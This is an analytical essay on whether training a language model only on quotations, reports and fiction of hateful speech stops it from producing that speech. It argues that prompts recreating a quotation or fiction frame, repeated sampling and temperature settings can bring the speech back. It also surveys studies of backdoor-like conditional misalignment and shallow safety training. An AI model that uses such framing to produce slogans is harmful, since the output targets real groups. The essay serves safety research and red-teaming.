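# Fictional and quoted framing as a route to harmful speech that a language model learned only from mentions

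## Harmful speech that a model meets only as quotation, report or fiction

Language models learn from large collections of text that include hateful, threatening and deceitful speech. Some of the people who wrote it meant it, but others were quoting it or writing fiction. Reporters quote a demagogue, historians reprint his speeches, witnesses tell a court what he shouted, and novelists write lines for characters like him. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists reporting, teaching, legal disclosure and personal testimony as settings in which people need to repeat harmful language.

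A model has mention-only exposure to harmful content when its training data contains that content only as quotation, report or fiction, never as an author's own speech. This could happen by accident, if a piece of propaganda survives only in histories. A developer could also do it deliberately, by removing propaganda pamphlets from the training data and keeping the books about them, or by rewriting harmful pages as reports, in the hope that the model will know about the pamphlets but not write new ones. Whether that hope is reasonable depends first on how quotation marks affect what the model learns in training.

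### What the training loss counts

Before training, software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training runs through the documents, compares these probabilities with the token that really did come next, and shifts the weights a little so that this token would have had a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss. For a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

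$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives the loss as an average over the training text. Each term in the average is zero if the model gave the true next token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

Suppose a newspaper prints the sentence *The speaker shouted, "[SLOGAN]"*, where [SLOGAN] stands for a hateful slogan four tokens long. If a half-trained model gives those tokens the probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their loss terms are about 2.30, 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 (using natural logarithms), so the slogan adds roughly 3.3 to the loss. Training lowers this number by making the four tokens more probable after the words that preceded them. The same slogan, printed without quotation marks in its original pamphlet, adds four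 terms of the same form. The opening quotation mark has its own term and is part of the context on which the slogan's probabilities depend, so it can affect *when* the slogan becomes probable, but the loss still counts the slogan's tokens in full.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reproduces the lines of nanoGPT, a small training program, that compute the loss. One function call compares the model's output with the target tokens, which are the same text shifted by one position. The call takes no label for who is speaking or whether they mean it. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), which sets out a training recipe for a newer design, also counts every token after the start marker at this stage. Some methods treat tokens differently. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025)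 apply a different loss to tokens that a classifier has flagged, because they think the uniform loss ties understanding a text to being able to generate it.

Izzo also shows that a model flexible enough to represent any function would minimize the uniform loss by copying frequencies from the training data. It would give each token a probability equal to the fraction of times that token followed the context. Contexts of twenty tokens or more seldom recur except in duplicated text, so most of them have only one continuation in the data, and the model would give it probability 1. If the context is a page of a history book that breaks off at an opening quotation mark, that continuation is the quotation.

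Real models match this table only partly. Izzo compared the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion weights, with counts from their training text. In a sample of contexts stratified by length and frequency, the models matched the counts almost perfectly for 20% of contexts but differed widely for a long tail of others. The table also has no entry for contexts that never occurred in training, which include nearly everything users type. A model's behaviour in those contexts depends on how it generalises, which can't be determined from the counts.

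### Base models, assistant models and prompts

A model that has had only this training is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given the opening of a recipe, it writes more of the recipe. Companies train the base model further to answer users and decline some of their requests, which produces an assistant model. OLMo 2 1B, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, comes in both versions. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), the assistant version went through supervised fine-tuning (imitation of sample answers), training on preferences between answers, and then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

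Supervised fine-tuning distinguishes between speakers, but not between quoted words and the speaker's own. In the recipe of *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, only the assistant's tokens enter the loss, while the user's tokens stay in the context. So a slogan quoted in a user's question adds nothing to the loss, but one quoted in the sample answer counts in full, as it would in a newspaper article in the training data.

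Users steer either kind of model with a prompt, the text that comes before the model's output. In the formula above, the prompt serves as the earlier tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, showed that the model could perform a task when prompted with an instruction or a set of worked examples, typically 10 to 100, with no change to its weights.

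An assistant's reply is also a continuation of its prompt. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how a base model becomes a rudimentary assistant when given a prompt written as a dialogue between a user and a helpful Assistant. They argue that continuing a story well requires some model of what its characters believe and want, and they treat the Assistant as one more character, which later training refines. They are unsure how complete this account is, but even if it is incomplete, whoever writes the prompt can recreate the context in which a quotation appeared.

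### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between *using* words and *mentioning* them. In "Jim went to Paris", the writer uses the name to talk about a man. In "'Jim' has three letters", the writer mentions the name to talk about a word (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Quotation*, 2005). Using harmful words means asserting something with them or performing an act such as an insult, a threat or a call to violence. Mentioning them means displaying or discussing them, as a newspaper does when it quotes a pamphlet.

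Quotation marks don't reliably show whether words are being mentioned or used. Writers can mark a quotation with italics or indentation instead, and in casual online writing they often don't mark it at all. Gligorić and colleagues studied counterspeech, the replies people write against hateful or false posts. Across 1,826 pairs of post and reply, the longest run of text that a reply shared with its post averaged 3.44 words. Harmful phrases appear in these replies with little typography to set them off. Quotation marks can also enclose words that the writer is using. In "Quine said that quotation 'has a certain anomalous feature'", the quoted words report Quine's wording and also function as an ordinary part of the sentence. Philosophers call this mixed quotation, and it is common in newspapers. A columnist who writes that a speaker was right to warn of "[SLOGAN]" has both quoted the slogan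 and endorsed it.

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) pairs sentences in Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English) that share a slur and a target and differ only in the surrounding words. Its running example labels "She was called [SLUR]" as misogyny and "Calling a woman [SLUR] is wrong" as harmless. The first label is odd, because on the definition just given the sentence reports what somebody else called her, and a victim's friend could write it. The label fits only if the writer is joining in the insult, and the wording doesn't show whether that is the case.

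The frame is the surrounding text that marks words as quoted, reported or spoken by a character. It can be a verb such as "shouted", an indented block, a speaker's name followed by a colon, or the words "a novel" on a title page.

### Four kinds of mention

Mentions differ in how much of the original they carry. For a model this matters a great deal, since only words that stand on the page produce terms in the loss. The rally slogan can appear in four ways:

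| Kind of mention | The slogan in this form | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | The speaker shouted, "[SLOGAN]". | The words, and the content with them |
| Indirect report | The speaker told the crowd that [the slogan's claim, in the reporter's words]. | The content, in other words |
| Description | The speaker shouted a racist slogan. | Neither |
| Fiction | "[SLOGAN]", roared the captain, a character in a novel. | The words, which nobody asserts |

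Replacing a word with a synonym distinguishes direct quotation from indirect report. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor", although the two mean the same. A direct quotation also becomes false when someone changes its words, while an indirect report stays true under any fair paraphrase. Training a model on an indirect report of a slogan therefore makes the paraphrase more probable, but not the slogan's own wording. In mixed quotation, the words inside the quotation marks count as direct quotation and the rest as indirect report.

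Of the four, description gives a model the least of the harmful speech itself. A model that reads a thousand times that crowds shouted racist slogans learns that such slogans exist, who shouts them and the tone of newspaper coverage. These reports never train it to predict the words of a slogan, so to produce one it would have to invent it.

Fiction needs more explanation, because a villain's line looks like direct quotation but has no earlier speaker to quote. The standard account comes from the philosopher John Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975). Searle begins with the rules of assertion, under which a speaker commits himself to the truth of what he says, must be in a position to give evidence or reasons for it, and commits himself to believing it. These rules bind a New York Times reporter but not Iris Murdoch when she opens a novel with a second lieutenant pottering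 in a Dublin garden in 1916. Nobody would call her a liar on learning that the lieutenant never existed. On Searle's account, she *pretends* to assert, without intending to deceive. Her words keep their ordinary meanings, but a set of conventions suspends the commitments that assertion normally carries.

Searle rejected the rival view that telling a story is a speech act of its own kind. He argued that a sentence's meaning generally determines which act it performs, so if sentences in fiction performed different acts, their words would need different meanings, and readers would have to learn a second set. The rival view still has defenders, among them the philosopher Manuel García-Carpintero in *Predelli on Fictional Discourse*. The sorting above does not depend on which view is right, because most accounts of fiction agree, as García-Carpintero observes elsewhere, that an author does not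 assert the propositions that make up the story.

Two other points in Searle's paper bear more directly on language models. First, an author pretends to assert something by actually writing the sentences, much as a child pretends to drive a parked car by actually turning the wheel. Because the words are real even when the assertion is pretended, a villain's slogan adds exactly as much to the training loss as a real one. Second, Searle claims that no property of a text, in its grammar or its meaning, identifies it as fiction; only the author's intentions do. A model in training gets the text but not the intentions. In practice, novels contain many signs that they are fiction, such as "roared the captain", and a model can learn to recognize them. But these signs are conventions of the genre, and any particular page may lack them.

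### Four harder documents

In long documents, it is harder to tell mentions of harmful speech from uses of it than in the examples of a rally and a single sentence, mostly because the text that marks the words as quotation, report or fiction can be far from them.

When a history book quotes a whole speech directly, the only frame may be a sentence or two of introduction. The Pythia models that Izzo studied were trained on text split into consecutive stretches of about 2,050 tokens. An hour-long speech runs to about 8,000 words, perhaps 10,000 tokens, so at least three of these stretches contain only the speech, wherever the cuts fall. Training on those stretches is the same as training on the speaker's own printed text. Longer stretches make this rarer, but the introduction is still just as far from the end of the speech.

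An annotated scholarly edition of a hateful book quotes the whole book, and the editor asserts only the preface and the notes on the book's errors. If the notes sit between the paragraphs, training teaches the model to expect a rebuttal after a hateful claim, which is probably useful, but the claim's tokens still count fully in the loss. If the notes are at the back, or someone has copied the text to a website without them, the frame is gone and the model trains on the original book.

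A court transcript prints each person's words after their name, without quotation marks. If a defendant repeats [SLOGAN] in the dock and means it, he has used it and the transcript mentions it. If a witness testifies that the defendant shouted it, the witness mentions it and the transcript quotes that mention. For training purposes, both are direct quotation, and the frame is at least close by, since a new name and colon mark every change of speaker.

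The novel with a hateful narrator is the hardest case to classify. Searle discusses first-person stories through Dr Watson, and says Conan Doyle is pretending to be Watson making assertions about his friend Sherlock Holmes. In the same way, the author of the hateful novel is pretending to be a bigot making assertions, so the novel counts as fiction by the sorting above. But it has no quotation marks and no speaker like the roaring captain, and a page from the middle may read just like a page from a sincere memoir. Searle also points out that novels can contain serious assertions, such as Tolstoy's opening remark about happy and unhappy families, and that an author can use a whole work of fiction to convey a message that no sentence in it states. A propagandist who writes a novel to spread hatred therefore conveys its slogans in earnest without asserting any of them. That novel belongs with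 the pamphlets, and mention-only exposure would have to exclude it, but a filter that looked only for the outward signs of fiction would let it through.

Each of these documents contains the harmful words in full. Mention-only exposure therefore describes the documents and their authors, and it can be true of every document in a collection even if a fair share of the passages reach the model without the text that marks them as quotation, report or fiction.

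### Framed rate and unframed rate

Two rates measure how often such a model produces the harmful content. The framed rate is how often it does so when the prompt has a matching frame, meaning the same kind of frame in which the content appeared in training. A matching frame could be a news report if the model was trained on news reports that quoted a slogan, or a scene from a novel if the slogan appeared in novels. The unframed rate is how often the model produces the content on ordinary prompts without a matching frame. Suppose the model produces the content on 300 of 1,000 prompts that open a scene at a rally and on 2 of 1,000 ordinary questions about immigration. The framed rate is then 30% and the unframed rate is 0.2%.

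Producing "the content" can mean either verbatim recall or production in kind. In verbatim recall, the model repeats a particular training passage word for word. In production in kind, it writes new text of the same harmful type, such as a fresh slogan. Verbatim recall is easy to check because a program can search the output for the passage, but a long paragraph is better evidence than a four-token slogan, which is too short to prove much.

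Measuring production in kind requires a judge, human or machine, that can tell use from mention. When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether hateful language was used or mentioned, it mistook 20% of the counterspeech mentions for use. When they asked it instead whether a text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the counterspeech. Even the smaller error can exceed a small true rate. If 5% of a model's ordinary replies repeat a hateful claim in order to reject it, and the judge wrongly flags 9% of those, the measured unframed rate rises by 0.45 percentage points, more than twice the true rate in the example above. Newer models probably judge better. A frontier model labelled every pair in Yadav and Bhardwaj's set correctly, while the best of their simple classifiers got 82% of the slur pairs right. But the sentences come from templates, and Yadav and Bhardwaj present the perfect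 score as an "author-model ceiling", not as the result of an independent test.

Both rates measure how often a model produces the content, not whether the content does harm in that context. Whether a slur inside quotation marks still wounds, for instance, is a separate dispute. The rates also need to be compared with two baselines. A capable model might compose an insult that was not in its training data, so a framed rate of 30% means little without the rates for a model that was never trained on the content and for one trained on the pamphlets themselves.

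The question is how high the framed and unframed rates are after mention-only exposure, and how far each is from those two comparisons. If the framed rate is high and the unframed rate is near that of a model that never met the content, the model produces the speech mainly when a prompt supplies the frame, and anyone can write such a prompt. If both rates are high, the model also produces the speech outside quotation, report or fiction. The training loss does not determine which outcome occurs. Minimizing it raises the slogan's probability after the text that preceded it in training, but only experiments can show how far that increase spreads to other prompts.

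## Why a prompt that recreates the frame can bring the words back

A model that has met a slogan only inside quotations may still write it when a prompt sets up another quotation. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Training rewards the model for predicting the quoted words after the text that introduces them.
2. The model therefore learns how probable the words are given the frame, and it learns no ban on the words.
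3. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the frame.
4. The words that the model produces are the same in any frame.

If all four hold, the fact that nobody in the training data asserted the slogan does not by itself lower the framed rate. Something else might lower it, such as the rarity of the passage or later training as an assistant.

### What the loss rewards

Every token of a quoted slogan counts in the training loss, and a short calculation shows which probability the loss favours. Take a frame that occurs many times in the training text, and let $q$ be the fraction of those occurrences in which the slogan comes next. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the slogan after that frame. A slogan has several tokens, but Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, note that a model's probability for a whole text is just the product of its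 probabilities for each next token. The part of the average loss that depends on $p$ is then

$$\ell(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = q$, so here, as in general, the loss is lowest when the model copies the frequencies in the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) writes the loss as the KL divergence between the data and the model (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) plus a constant that training can't change.

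Suppose the slogan follows the frame a fifth of the time ($q = 0.2$). A model that gives it probability 0.2 has an average loss of about 0.50. The loss rises to 0.93 at a probability of 0.01, to 1.38 at 0.001, and to infinity at zero. Training therefore penalizes a model that has learned the frame but gives the slogan too low a probability. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of loss a coverage metric, because a model can reach a low loss only by covering as much of the data as possible.

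Banning the words would require an extra term in the loss, which ordinary training lacks. Wang and colleagues tried one in their selective-loss method, a penalty that grows as the model's probability for a flagged token approaches 1. But the penalty applies to the token's probability given the preceding text, so it acts most directly on the slogan in the frames where the classifier flagged it, and only indirectly elsewhere.

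### Who chooses the frame

A model in training does not receive a label for each document's source, so it has to infer the source from the text so far. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a training set that mixes just two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Let $r$ be the model's estimate, given the text so far, that this text came from Reddit. The probability that the model gives a possible next token $w$ is then

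$$P(w) = r\,P_{\text{Reddit}}(w) + (1-r)\,P_{\text{Wikipedia}}(w)$$

The two probabilities on the right are those that $w$ would have after the same text if the source were certain. A few sentences in the style of Reddit could raise $r$ and make the model write like a Reddit user. The estimate $r$, in their phrase, "belongs to whoever writes the context", and the prompt is the part of the context that a user writes. The equation is a deliberate simplification, but it carries over easily to quotations if two frames, quotation and plain assertion, replace the two sources.

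Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested how naming a source in the prompt affects toxic output. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of it, and for the last 10% they left the domains out. They then sampled 4,096 short texts with Wikipedia's domain as the prompt and another set with no prompt, and scored both sets with an automatic toxicity classifier. The Wikipedia prompt made toxic text several times less likely. It also helped, though less, with a model trained on the same kind of data without the added domains. The model could still write toxic text, because the prompt only made such text improbable and didn't change the weights.

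Gao and colleagues steered toward clean text, but a prompt can also steer the other way. When they put the domain of 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive posts, before a set of commonsense questions, the model got 53.6% right, compared with 60.9% when they used the domain of a trivia site. The test measured accuracy, not toxicity, and a web domain labels a whole document, whereas a quotation frame may cover one line. Still, the results support the premise that a model learns different probabilities for different sources and that a few words at the start of a prompt select among them.

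Users don't always write the whole context. In a commercial product, the company usually puts its own instructions ahead of the user's message, which makes it harder to pass a conversation off as a page of a history book. Castillo and colleagues go further by giving the model a separate input that describes what to write and that the text can't alter. With that design, the prompt's author doesn't fully choose the frame. Most current models, however, read instructions and everything else in a single stream of text.

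The last premise, that the words are the same in any frame, matters in practice when a prompt ends at an opening quotation mark. The frame is then in the prompt, and the model outputs only what comes after it. Someone who copies the output without the prompt has the slogan as it appeared in the pamphlet, without the reporter or the word "shouted", though perhaps with a stray quotation mark.

### A worked case

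Suppose some kind of quotation frame opens in 1,000 places in the training text, and [SLOGAN] follows in 200 of them. In another 9,000 places, an author asserts something on the same subject without a frame, and the slogan never follows. If, for simplicity, we treat all the places of each type as a single context, a model that fits this text perfectly gives the slogan a probability of 0.2 with the frame and 0 without it.

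Putting the pamphlets back makes the slogan follow 450 of the 9,000 plain assertions, which raises the ideal unframed probability from 0 to 5%. The framed probability stays at 20%, because the slogan still follows 200 of the 1,000 quotation frames. In this idealized case, removing the pamphlets stops the slogan on ordinary prompts but makes it no less likely on prompts with a matching frame.

A user who gets an innocent continuation can try again. If the chance of the slogan in one sample is $p$, the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* to measure how easily people can extract training text from a model. With the frame, $p$ is 0.2, so the chance is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89, in ten samples and above 0.99 in twenty-one.

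The same model looks almost harmless when its replies are averaged over all users' prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 has the frame, and the slogan appears in 20% of replies to those prompts, it appears in only 0.02% of all replies. An auditor who samples one reply to each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has about an 82% chance of never seeing the slogan, while an auditor who writes the frame and takes only 20 samples has about a 99% chance of seeing it. An overall rate near zero is therefore very weak evidence that the framed rate is low.

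Even an ambiguous prompt can bring the slogan back. If the model's estimate is evenly split between a quotation and a plain assertion, the equation for mixed sources gives the slogan a probability of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

The settings used to turn the model's probabilities into text also matter. Some software always picks the most probable next token. If the other 800 quotations all begin with the same harmless word, that word has probability 0.8, and such software never produces the slogan. If they all begin with different words, each has a probability of only 0.001, and the software always produces the slogan, even though it is equally common in the training data in both cases. Lowering the temperature, a setting that favours probable tokens, has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the slogan's probability falls from 20% to about 6% in the first case and rises to about 98% in the second,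 assuming that its first word determines the rest. A test at a single setting can therefore be badly misleading. Hayes and colleagues report a passage that one model did not reproduce when it always took the most probable token, but did reproduce in 16.2% of random samples.

### Passages too rare to learn

The first difficulty is that real models don't fit their data ideally. In Izzo's comparison of the Pythia models with their training text, the 10% of contexts that the largest model matched best occurred a median of about 22,000 times in that text, and the 10% it matched worst occurred a median of 2 times. After a context it saw only once or twice, the model spreads its probability over many plausible continuations and seldom copies the one it saw. Such a model probably won't have learned an obscure speech well enough to repeat it if only one history book quotes it.

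But the same applies to a pamphlet that appears once, so this protection comes from rarity, not from the quotation marks. A famous line can appear a very large number of times even if the training data only mentions it. Historians, reporters and textbook writers tend to quote the same few sentences of a demagogue, so removing his collected speeches from the training data removes the passages nobody quotes and leaves those sentences in place.

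Rarity also does more to keep a model from repeating exact wording than from producing the same type of speech. Izzo found that the model still gave middling probabilities to some rare sequences, such as error reports from computer programs, because it could predict them from similar text elsewhere. Political slogans can be about as formulaic. A model that has read thousands of them in quotations may complete the frame with something very like a particular slogan, even if it never learned that slogan.

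Izzo found that, among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the models did worst where many different continuations were possible. He measured this with entropy, which is higher when the next token is harder to predict. Several frequent but badly fitted contexts had entropies between about 4 and 6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the 800 other quotations in the worked case all begin differently, its entropy is about 5.8 nats, so a real model might miss the 20% by a wide margin. In Izzo's examples the models were less certain than the data warranted, which suggests that they would put the slogan below 20%. But many of his examples were short fragments of computer code, and the fit improved with longer inputs, so the error may be smaller when a page of narrative leads up to the quotation.

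### Rebuttals that come with the quotation

Responsible writers rarely quote propaganda without comment. A newspaper follows a false claim with a correction, a textbook explains who invented it and why, and a person replying online may quote an insult to reject it. A model trained on these documents learns to write the correction too. This is the best reason to think that training only on mentions differs from training on propaganda pamphlets, which never include corrections.

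Some evidence shows that models do learn to correct false claims. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, and paired each with a fact-checker's correction. They fine-tuned four small assistant models on a dataset in which these pairs made up 5% and the rest were true questions and answers. On 200 false claims that were not in the training set, the models' average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of health claims but only 61.8% of political ones, so the habit partly carried over to new subjects. Three of the four models improved by exactly 31.5 percentage points, which is an odd coincidence, and the experiment is worth repeating independently.

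These figures measure how a model responds to a false claim it is given, while the framed rate measures whether the model produces the claim itself. Raza and colleagues point out that a model might correctly answer that the earth is round and yet write flat-earth material when prompted to argue that it is flat. They want future benchmarks to test this separately.

The order of the words explains how both can be true of one model. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a slogan followed by a rebuttal is

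$$p(\text{slogan, rebuttal} \mid \text{frame}) = p(\text{slogan} \mid \text{frame}) \times p(\text{rebuttal} \mid \text{frame, slogan})$$

In the worked case, suppose a rebuttal follows 90% of the quoted slogans. The model then produces the slogan with a rebuttal 18% of the time and alone 2% of the time, which adds up to the same 20% framed rate as before. The rebuttal affects only what comes after the slogan, which the model has already written. A user can stop the output at the closing quotation mark or delete the rebuttal.

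The rebuttals still have some value. A student who asks for a passage about the rally and reads it to the end gets the slogan together with the reasons to reject it, as the reader of a decent newspaper would. But this does little to stop someone who wants the slogan from copying it without the rebuttal.

When the warning comes before the slogan, it is part of the text that the slogan's probability depends on. If every quotation of the slogan in the training data followed a sentence calling it propaganda, a prompt without that sentence would match the data less closely and might make the slogan less probable. But anyone can add such a sentence to a prompt, and the closer match may then make the slogan more probable.

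Labels at the top of a document don't stop a model from learning what is below them either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied how deeply models come to believe false facts that researchers plant in their training data. Some of the planted documents opened with a statement that they were synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. Training on them could still increase the model's belief in the false facts, although the labels weakened the effect. The planted facts stopped influencing the model's normal answers only when the researchers also had it *pretend* that the documents were true. This is encouraging for ordinary questions, which the model answers in its usual truthful character, but a user who recreates a frame in a prompt is asking the model to pretend.

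### Weights shared between frames

A model uses the same weights to compute probabilities after every kind of text, including quotations and assertions, so a change that makes the slogan likelier in one place can make it likelier elsewhere. Training on the 9,000 plain assertions in which the slogan never appears also changes those weights, and can make the slogan less likely in other kinds of text.

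Suppose the model in the worked case can't tell frames apart at all. Its best fit is then to give the slogan the same probability in all 10,000 contexts, which is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The framed rate falls from 20% to 2%, and the unframed rate rises from 0 to 2%. Blurring the frames lowers the framed rate, as the objection requires, but it does so by letting the slogan into ordinary answers, which mention-only exposure was supposed to protect. At 2%, a user who draws 100 samples still has about an 87% chance of seeing the slogan.

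Real models lie between the two extremes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which all the fish recipes, 20% of the total, were poisonous and the rest were not. In tests, the model gave no harmful answers to general questions unrelated to fish. When the researchers rewrote the same questions to mention fishing trips or the maritime industry, it gave harmful answers to two of them 8.7% and 4.3% of the time. The model had separated the contexts sharply, but an innocuous change of topic brought the harmful behaviour back.

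Other models separate their contexts less cleanly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to tie bad behaviour to a made-up token, but the behaviour could still be elicited without the token. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) traces a similar failure to contexts that look alike in the model's internal representations. Experiments would have to measure how much leaks from quotation into plain assertion, but the worked case shows a problem either way. If little leaks, the framed rate can stay close to its ideal value, and if a lot leaks, the framed rate drops but the unframed rate rises.

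### Assistant training

Most people use assistant models, and assistant training changes the probabilities that the base model learned. It can make a refusal much more probable than a slogan, even when the prompt includes a frame. In that case, the rate calculated for the base model on framed prompts no longer applies to the assistant.

Assistant training can reduce the rate, but the reduction shouldn't be credited to mention-only exposure, because the same training would also reduce the rate in a model trained on the pamphlets. Assistant training may work better on a model whose training data never asserted the slogan. The four premises don't rule that out, but it would need its own evidence.

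A reduction also has to be very large to matter against repeated attempts. If assistant training cut the framed probability from 20% to 1%, ten samples would have about a 10% chance of producing the slogan at least once, and 459 samples would have a 99% chance. A company can limit how many requests each user makes, which Hayes and colleagues mention as a way to keep extraction impractical. Nobody can enforce such a limit on a model that anyone can download.

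The training may also work better in some contexts than in others. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, which made them give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave harmful answers when prompts contained cues from the coding data. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that the differences between an assistant model and its base model generally fade as the response gets longer. When a user asks an assistant to play a villain, its response depends partly on these limits of the training and also on what developers have decided to allow.

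### How each kind of mention fares

The argument is strongest for direct quotation, which includes the original words. Some kinds of mention leave those words out, and in those cases the premise that training rewards the model for producing the words is false.

| Kind of mention | Premise that fails | What a matching frame can bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | None | The original words |
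| Quotation with the slur blanked out | "Training rewards the words", for the slur only | The sentence with its gap, unless the model fills the gap from other text |
| Indirect report | "Training rewards the words", for the original wording | The claim, in the reporter's words or new ones |
| Description | "Training rewards the words", for both wording and claim | Whatever the model can invent |
| Fiction | None for the string itself, though the words may do less outside the story | The character's lines |

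If a speech was quoted at length and the model trained on passages of it without their introduction, the slogan follows the speaker's own earlier sentences in those passages, with no quotation frame. A prompt that continues in the speaker's style may then be enough to bring the slogan back, and it hardly matters who chooses the frame.

Indirect reports protect against verbatim recall, and developers can produce them deliberately. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages into a collection of about 100 billion tokens. They instructed it to put a disclaimer before any sensitive idea and to write sentences that would each be safe if read alone. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. Training a model only on the rewritten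 version does not teach it to predict the original wording.

A model can still express content that it has read only in indirect report. In *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers trained a model on documents about invented facts and never showed it questions about them. Its loss on the answers to such questions still fell, which did not happen when it trained on ordinary web text alone. Leaving out all the documents in one style, such as news or blogs, made little difference. The model had learned the facts in a form that it could use in a different kind of text. A model that reads a hundred fair summaries of a conspiracy theory could probably do the same, and write the theory in a believer's voice when a prompt sets up a believer as the speaker. Indirect report therefore lowers the risk that a model will repeat harmful speech verbatim much more than the risk that it will write new speech of the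 same kind.

Even a description such as "a racist slogan" teaches a model that a slogan belongs at that point in the story, and a capable model can try to write one using other text from its training data.

Fiction satisfies all four premises as far as the words go, but its words can be less harmful outside the story. A villain's speech against an invented people threatens nobody when someone copies it onto a leaflet. A rally slogan quoted in a newspaper names a real group, so it could be used there unchanged. But replacing an invented name with a real one takes a single edit, and many novels already name real groups.

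## Word-for-word recall of passages that were only quoted

If a matching frame brings quoted words back, the clearest sign would be a model repeating a long quotation exactly. Researchers have measured verbatim recall for years, mainly because a model that repeats its training data can leak private details or infringe copyright. They have seldom recorded whether a recalled passage was a quotation or the author's own words, so applying most of their results to quoted text relies on the fact that the training loss treats both alike. Fiction is better covered, since some of the largest tests use novels.

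### How to test for recall

To test for word-for-word recall, a researcher splits a passage from the training data in two, prompts the model with the first part (the prefix), and compares its continuation with the second part (the suffix). Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a suffix extractable if the model reproduces it exactly while choosing the most probable token at each step. Their suffixes were 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

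Always picking the top token gives a yes or a no. The probability of the suffix is more informative, because it is also the share of random attempts that would reproduce it. Like the probability of any text, it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix}) = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here the prefix has $a$ tokens and the suffix has $j$. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.98, the suffix has a probability of $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, and about one attempt in three succeeds. At 0.90 per token the figure is about 0.005, or one attempt in 200. The product shrinks so fast that length matters as much as how well the model has learned each word:

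| Probability of each token | 4-token slogan | 50-token passage | 500-token speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.005 | about $10^{-23}$ |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

To recite a speech word for word, a model must give the correct next word a probability near 1 at every step, but a slogan is short enough that the model can produce it reliably with somewhat lower probabilities.

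A match is weak evidence of memorization if any competent model could have guessed the text, so these tests need controls. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% correctly, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%. The difference is a fair measure of memorization.

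### Repetition, prefix length and size

Carlini and colleagues studied the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion weights and are very small by current standards. Their main sample deliberately over-represented text that recurs in the training data, so its percentages show trends but are poor estimates of overall rates. In that sample, the models rarely reproduced sequences that had appeared only a few times. Given 150 tokens of prefix, the 2.7-billion-weight model reproduced 53.6% of sequences that had appeared 100 times. A tenfold increase in model size raised recall by about 19 percentage points.

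Longer prefixes also uncovered more memorized text. The 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of the sequences after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token one. Carlini and colleagues call this the discoverability phenomenon, meaning that some memorized passages appear only when the prompt includes enough of the preceding text. If a short prompt fails to produce a passage, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

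None of these trends is universal. Meta trained its OPT models on data that overlapped with GPT-Neo's but had been deduplicated (stripped of repeated text). Their recall followed a similar curve at a far lower level, and an OPT model with 66 billion weights recalled a smaller share of the test text than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether deduplication or other differences in the training data explained the gap.

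### Novels that come back whole

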